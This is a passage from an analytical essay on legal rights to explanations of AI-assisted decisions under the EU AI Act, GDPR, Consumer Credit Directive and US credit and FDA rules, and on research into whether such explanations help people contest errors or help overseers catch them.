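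The article is stricter about identifying people from a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

### An explanation for the person affected

Article 86 goes further than the GDPR by covering decisions a human makes with help from AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

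Suppose an employer reads an AI system's ranking of 200 applicants, interviews the top ten and hires one. To rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, an applicant ranked 60th would have to show that a computer alone rejected them, which may be difficult. Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires only that the employer based the decision on the ranking. The employer would then have to explain what part the ranking played and what mattered most in the decision.

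The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated decisions. It also excludes systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supplies, and systems that are high-risk only because of Annex I. Software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays would normally belong to the second group because it is a medical device, so the hospital would receive instructions under Article 13, but the patient would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

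Article 86 also doesn't say what the person should be able to do with the explanation, or give them a right to contest the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86's place in a section called "Remedies" gives this reading some support. The CJEU read a similar purpose into the GDPR's vaguer words about "logic", but it could do so partly because the GDPR has a separate right to contest automated decisions, which Article 86 does not have alongside it.

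### Which parts of the AI Act apply now?

Articles 13, 14 and 86 were all due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that postponed parts of the Act because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The main rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I.

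Article 86 wasn't delayed with them, because the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also describes the high-risk delay as limited to those three sections, and gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. So, on paper, the right to an explanation is already in force.

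It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It refers to high-risk systems, but the rule that makes the uses in Annex III high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a company could argue that no system will legally count as high-risk until December 2027. A rejected applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The applicant's reading has some appeal, because under the company's reading, leaving Article 86 on its original date would have had no effect.

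Even if the applicant won that argument, the Act might not cover the system. Under the amended Article 111, the Act generally covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank using a credit-scoring system that went on sale in 2025 might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86, even in 2030, if the design stayed the same. That could depend on whether refitting the model to new data each year counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

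People also need to know that a system was involved before they can ask about it. The Act requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. But that duty is in Article 26, part of one of the postponed sections.

### A newer right for borrowers

For now, someone refused credit in the EU has better options elsewhere. The amendment to the AI Act leaves the GDPR untouched, and a new right took effect on 20 November 2026 under Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. It applies when a lender's assessment of whether someone can repay a loan involves automated processing of personal data. The borrower can then ask the lender for three things:

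- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- a chance to give their own view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision

The word "involves" means that a borrower doesn't have to show that a computer made the decision alone, or that the lender drew strongly on a score. The duty also falls on the lender, whom the borrower knows, rather than on a scoring company that the borrower may never have heard of. A lender that buys scores will therefore need enough information from the seller to explain them.

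The law is a directive, so each country implements it through its own legislation, and details can differ. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* considers the GDPR an important guide to what the explanation should contain, because the two laws' wording is so similar, but acknowledges that not everyone agrees. If courts use the GDPR this way, a lender couldn't satisfy the directive by sending a borrower its formula.

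### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for denying credit since the 1970s, long before machine learning was common in lending. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. This applies whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

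Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that denies credit to give the principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. However, the official commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can list "length of residence" without saying that one year was too short. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

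For scoring systems, the commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. These can give different answers. Suppose that an applicant gets 20 points for payment record and 10 for length of residence:

| | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
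|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 30 | 30 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 15 points short on payment record and 20 short on residence, so residence comes first. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 25 and 20, so payment record comes first. Both orders are acceptable. For a score that simply adds up points, SHAP gives the same gaps as the second comparison, but with the opposite sign.

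In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that a lender can't use a model so complex that it prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that being unable to work out those reasons is no excuse. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau warned lenders not to pick the closest item from the regulation's sample list when it doesn't reflect the real reason. The circulars interpret a duty that comes from the Act and Regulation B. If the bureau withdrew the circulars, lenders would still have to give specific reasons, but they would have more room to argue about how precise those reasons have to be.

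The notice is meant to help applicants recognise discrimination and learn what to improve. Unlike the European rules for borrowers, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't entitle applicants to a human review. An applicant who learns that a wrong entry in a credit report led to the decision can dispute the entry under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

### Software that advises doctors

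American law treats explanations for doctors differently, as a way for a company to avoid regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but since 2016 a federal statute has excluded some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional isn't meant to rely primarily on the software.

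A company can still sell software that doesn't meet this condition, including black boxes, but the FDA will regulate it as a device. The condition reflects the idea that a doctor who can check the software's reasons is a safeguard, so the agency has less need to check the software itself.

Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exclusion, however well its output is explained, because a separate condition in the statute rules it out. The FDA would therefore still regulate the X-ray and skin-lesion systems in the experiments. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the exclusion to be more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation, but it can't change the requirement for independent review, which is in the statute.

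### The duties by purpose

The table sorts these rules by what the recipient is supposed to do with the information. It does not show whether an explanation that meets the rules is useful for that purpose.

| Purpose | Rule | Who informs whom | What they must provide | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the system properly | AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Instructions, accuracy, limits, help with interpreting outputs | From December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (Annex I) |
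| Use the system properly | FDA exclusion | Software company to health professional | The basis for each recommendation | Now, for software that avoids device regulation |
| Oversee the system | AI Act, Article 14 | Provider to the deployer's overseers | A design that lets them monitor, interpret, override and stop it | Same dates as Article 13 |
| Challenge a decision | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Company responsible for the data to the person | The procedure and principles applied to their data | Now |
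| Challenge a decision | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to borrower | An explanation of the assessment, and a review on request | Since November 2026 |
| Challenge a decision (implied) | AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Since August 2026 on paper |
| Challenge a decision (indirectly) | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender to applicant | The specific principal reasons for refusal | Now |

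## Would a legally sufficient explanation help someone find and contest an error?

The EU's top court has ruled that an explanation of an automated decision must enable the person to challenge it, and has suggested that a counterfactual might be enough. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that counterfactuals and similar explanations don't give people good enough grounds to get a decision overturned.

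Contesting a decision is different from seeking recourse. A rejected borrower who seeks recourse accepts the lender's judgment and asks what to change, such as paying off another loan, while one who contests the decision thinks the lender got it wrong. A letter saying that the borrower would have been approved with one late payment instead of three shows how to do better next time, but not whether the rejection was a mistake.

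### When is a decision wrong?

Take a lender that wants to lend only to people who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues use two standards for its decisions:

- A decision is normatively correct if it matches the true outcome, so the lender approves someone who would repay and rejects someone who wouldn't.
- A decision is epistemically correct if it matches what the person's data warrant at the lender's chosen risk threshold, τ. The lender should approve when P(repays | data) > τ.

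Suppose the repayment threshold τ is 80%, and 100 applicants have identical data. If 70 of them would repay, the data warrant rejecting all 100. Every rejection is epistemically correct, but 70 are normatively wrong. Nobody will learn which 70, because the lender gives none of the 100 a loan.

The lender doesn't know the true probability, so it estimates it by applying a model to whatever data it has on file. A decision can therefore be epistemically wrong because the model's estimate is inaccurate or because the file contains errors.

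### The applicant who should have asked for more

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on records of 1,000 German borrowers and looked for rejected applicants who had come close to approval. The model rejected one applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also indicated that, for similar applicants, requesting a larger loan raised the estimated chance of repayment.

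This looks absurd, since a larger loan is normally harder to repay, and an applicant who learned of it might feel sure that the rejection was a mistake. But the invented figures below show two possibilities, assuming that the threshold is 50% and that common sense is right that asking for more never helps.

| Loan requested | Model's estimate | What the data warrant, case A | What the data warrant, case B |
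|---|---|---|---|
| 1,344 | 45%: reject | 60%: approve | 40%: reject |
| 1,382 | 55%: approve | 59%: approve | 39%: reject |

In case A, the lender should have approved the applicant. In case B, the lender was right to reject the applicant, but the model would have wrongly approved the larger loan. The applicant gets the same explanation in both cases, so they can tell that the model is wrong about either their application or a similar one, but not which.

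LIME's result shows even less, because the model's estimates can be wrong without any decision being wrong. If the model gave 20% for the smaller loan and 30% for the larger one, but the correct figures were 30% and 20%, the lender should still reject both.

Freiesleben and colleagues call this a very weak signal, because most models make errors somewhere. That seems too dismissive. If common sense is right, at least one of two specific decisions is wrong, and one of the two is the applicant's, so a careful lender would want to look again. But common sense may be wrong. In the data, larger loans might have gone to people the bank had checked more thoroughly, much as asthmatic patients got better care.

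The example also comes from a poor model. The researchers let the tree grow without limit, and it was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. The example proves the logical point, but it doesn't show how often a competent lender's model behaves so strangely.

### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards: disagreement among equally good models, wrong data, and overlooked facts.

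A lender could usually have trained many models that are about equally accurate (a Rashomon set) and differ only in details such as the random numbers used in training. Suppose it trains ten, and six reject an applicant while four approve. Whichever decision the data warrant, at least four of the models are wrong about this applicant, so a model chosen at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

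But a six-to-four split, like the larger loan, doesn't show that the rejection was the mistake. The applicant would have a much better case if nine of the ten models approved them and the lender happened to use the one that didn't. Yet the paper's measure of disagreement, the smaller of the two shares, would fall from 40% to 10%. So applicants should ask how many models approved them, not just how much the models disagreed.

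They may have trouble getting an answer. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR's right to an explanation could extend to such disagreement, and they cite a recital under which companies should minimise the risk of errors. However, the recital isn't binding. The court said a company must explain the procedure it actually applied, and that wouldn't obviously include models the lender never used.

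Wrong data are easier to contest. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its system finds her debts too high for her income. Suppose she earns €3,000 a month and pays €600 of it, or 20%, towards debts, but the bank has recorded payments of €1,600, or 53%. If the bank tells her that she would have been approved with a ratio below 40%, she can see that something is wrong. If it tells her that she would have been approved with a larger deposit, which may be equally true, she may never find out about the error.

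If the bank showed Aisha her file, she could find the error whichever counterfactual the bank had picked. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let her rerun the model with the correct figure. If the result changes, the bank can hardly defend the refusal without questioning its own model.

Existing law covers this kind of evidence best. The GDPR lets people see the data a company holds about them and get mistakes corrected, though it doesn't clearly let them rerun the model. Americans can dispute errors in their credit reports, and a lender's notice of the principal reasons for its decision may help them find those errors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its two circulars on complex models in May 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), but lenders must still give specific reasons.

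The model's data may also have left out something important. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and a version history of the essay, and a borrower might have a signed contract for a better job. The decision can be correct given the data the model had and wrong once someone considers the new fact. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the best possible model with extra information makes no more mistakes, on average, than the best possible model without it.

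In practice, the lender has no such model for job contracts, and borrowers will send in only the facts that help them, so someone has to judge how much the new evidence matters. The GDPR's right to human intervention and borrowers' new right to a review could both cover such evidence, but Article 86 of the AI Act provides neither right.

To challenge a decision over wrong data or an overlooked fact, a borrower needs to see their file and reach someone with the power to change it, but doesn't need to know how the model works. Companies may object that training extra models to provide evidence for a challenge costs money, and that letting people query a model could expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest is close to meaningless without such evidence, and that a lender that can't provide it perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

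### Enough for a review?

Other researchers expect more from explanations. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that people can combine an explanation with their own intuitions to notice an error, as the applicant for the 1,344-mark loan could. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who popularised counterfactual explanations in 2017, wrote that such explanations "can provide valuable information for data subjects to exercise their right to contest".

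This disagreement is partly about what the evidence has to achieve. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. They count a decision as contestable if a person can get the review. By that standard, the odd result about the larger loan could well be enough, although a review helps only if the reviewer doesn't simply defer to the model.

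Counterfactuals are most powerful for exposing discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. If a rejected job applicant learns that they would have got an interview had they been white, they need no further theory of what went wrong. But an employer can choose which counterfactual to send, and could truthfully tell the same applicant instead that they would have got an interview if they had a PhD.

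Checking every possibility is also hard. A model might favour white men without favouring white applicants or men in general, so testing race and sex separately would miss the bias. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of them to change. And if a model uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, changing the applicant's race has no effect on the result.

Other errors take expert knowledge to spot. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that his risk wouldn't be high if he ate meat. Vegan diets are often low in iron, so the pattern makes sense, but this patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. To use the explanation to argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him, he has to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

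Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of questions of their own, with help from a case worker. The number is limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private data about others. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend something similar for wrong data. The two groups disagree about what a single counterfactual can do, but both would replace the company's chosen explanation with the person's own questions.

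### Complying without helping anyone

Łukasz Górski argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that technical explanations can create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with the law while the loan applicant learns nothing useful. For example, a bank might report that being 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. The applicant can't get younger, and the figure doesn't show whether the bank was entitled to count age that way.

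Górski compares this with a court, where people expect a judge to justify a ruling with the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not with a description of the brain activity behind it. A bank should likewise justify refusing a loan by stating which facts about the borrower it relied on, which rules it applied, and why those facts led to a refusal under those rules.

A justification like this gives the borrower specific statements to dispute. But a bank can write a convincing justification for a wrong decision, just as a language model can write a convincing paragraph for the wrong drug. Aisha's bank could reasonably say that it doesn't lend to people who spend 53% of their income on debt. However good that argument is, it would help her only because it states the figure, which she could dispute if it were wrong.

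Hofit Wasserman-Rozen and Ran Gilad-Bachrach go further in *Lost in Translation* (2024), arguing that explanations strengthen the authority of the system that made the decision much more than they protect the person affected. They urge regulators to reconsider the right to an explanation. Doing so would be a mistake if people also lost the right to know which data a company used, because that is how many of them would discover an error.

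Lawyers don't seem to know which explanations would satisfy the law either. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal scholars several technical explanations of a credit decision and couldn't conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. A systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most academic work meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

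Sometimes the problem is the policy behind a system. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) asked 14 experts on AI regulation to advise a woman whom a French welfare agency's system had flagged for possible fraud. The system covers 13 million households and leads to about 100,000 investigations a year. It uses logistic regression, one of the most readable types of model. One expert still thought that she "doesn't stand a chance", because the chosen indicators count against people like her and she can hardly change them. Several experts preferred collective action, such as a class action against a pattern of decisions. A readable model could be quite useful for that, because campaigners could show which indicators the agency had chosen.

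### What experts make of the oversight duties

For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight European experts in law, compliance and AI about how to apply the AI Act's rules on interpreting and overseeing systems (Articles 13 and 14). Several complained that the Act doesn't specify what counts as interpretable. They worried that companies would give what one called "superficial explanations just to meet regulations". They also said that tools such as SHAP are too technical for most users, and that many companies lack staff who can apply them correctly.

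Two of the experts described a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, and one called it fundamental. "Fundamental" is too strong for data in tables, where the loss of accuracy is sometimes negligible. The researchers contacted 50 people to find these eight experts, most of whom work for companies that may have to comply, so their views may not be typical. But the worry about superficial compliance is reasonable, because a company can add a SHAP chart without checking whether it helps anyone.

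One response is to specify which technical properties an explanation should have. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by properties such as robustness, faithfulness and complexity, and matches these properties to the Act's requirements. Requiring such properties would rule out some bad methods, but a faithful and simple explanation can still lead people to accept a wrong output, as correct descriptions of chest X-rays did.

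### A test of whether an explanation improves oversight

A regulator could instead require evidence that overseers reject more wrong outputs with the explanation than without it. For software that classifies skin lesions as melanoma or harmless, such a test might work like this:

1. An independent laboratory collects photographs with biopsy results, so it knows which of the software's outputs are wrong. It keeps the software's usual error rate, say one output in ten.
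2. The laboratory randomly assigns dermatologists to two groups. Both groups see the photograph, the output and the software's confidence, and one group also sees the explanation.
3. Each dermatologist accepts or rejects 40 outputs, 4 of them wrong.
4. The explanation passes if the group that sees it rejects significantly more of the wrong outputs. The laboratory must also be able to rule out, with 95% confidence, that this group rejects over 5 percentage points more of the right ones.

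The size of the test depends on how small an improvement it has to detect. Suppose dermatologists reject 50% of wrong outputs without the explanation, and the regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, the number of wrong outputs each group must judge is:

n = 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

One person's judgments tend to resemble each other, which might raise this number by 15%. If each dermatologist judges four wrong outputs, the test needs about 110 dermatologists per group. Paying all 220 for two hours at €100 an hour would cost €44,000, plus the cost of recruitment, photographs and analysis. A company that sells medical software could afford this, though finding 220 dermatologists might not be easy. Detecting a rise of 5 points instead of 10 would take about four times as many.

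The pass mark also involves a judgment about how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. If an explanation raises the share of wrong outputs that people catch from 50% to 60%, they catch ten more. If it also raises the share of the 900 right outputs that they reject by 5 percentage points, they make 45 new errors. An explanation that only just met the limit would therefore do more good than harm only if accepting a wrong output were more than 4.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That may be true when the wrong output is a missed melanoma, but a regulator would need a stricter limit for less serious mistakes.

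Companies could game the test by choosing errors that are easy to spot, or by giving the comparison group a confusing display. To prevent this, an independent laboratory should choose the cases, and both groups should see the software's confidence. The laboratory would have to repeat the test after a major update, because a new model makes different mistakes. Even then, dermatologists who know they are in a test may be more careful than they are on a busy afternoon.

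The design suits diagnosis better than lending. A lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and some approved borrowers default because of bad luck that no overseer could have foreseen. For loans, the laboratory could plant errors in invented files and send volunteers rejection letters based on them. Some volunteers would get a counterfactual, and others would get the data the lender used. The laboratory would count how many found the planted error, and how many complained about a file that was correct. This test would be much cheaper because the volunteers wouldn't need any expertise, and it would directly measure whether an explanation enables people to challenge a decision.

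The technical standards for Article 14 could perhaps require the skin-lesion test, so a new law might not be needed. Some of the experts in Dhaini and colleagues' study also recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out ways of complying under supervision. These would be a good place to start.

### Compared with the alternatives

Lawmakers could require interpretable models instead. If a lender had to publish a short scorecard, Aisha could put in the correct figure and calculate the result herself. The lender couldn't pick a convenient counterfactual to show her, and nobody would have to limit questions. This would help people contest decisions, but on some data the scorecard would be noticeably less accurate than the model it replaced. The requirement also wouldn't guarantee better oversight, since people who could read the apartment formula were often worse at correcting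 its biggest errors.

Another option is to require proper validation instead of explanations. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* describes proposals for impact assessments and outside audits, which would shift the work from individuals to experts. Audits can find faults that no single applicant could see, such as a model that performs badly for one group. Huang and Grote object that this approach leaves out people's ability to act for themselves. A more practical objection is that an audit may show that a bank's model is 95% accurate but won't find the extra €1,000 in Aisha's file.

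The duties that most help people affected by a decision are therefore to show them their data, rerun the model after a correction, and have someone consider new evidence. These duties work whether the model is a scorecard or a black box, and they are less of a burden than giving up an accurate model.

Overseers always need validation, because they need to know how often a system is wrong. A functional test makes sense when a provider offers an explanation as a safeguard against the remaining errors. If the explanation failed the test, the provider could still sell the system, but it couldn't count the explanation towards its duties under Article 14. It would need another safeguard, such as a second person who judges the case before seeing the output.
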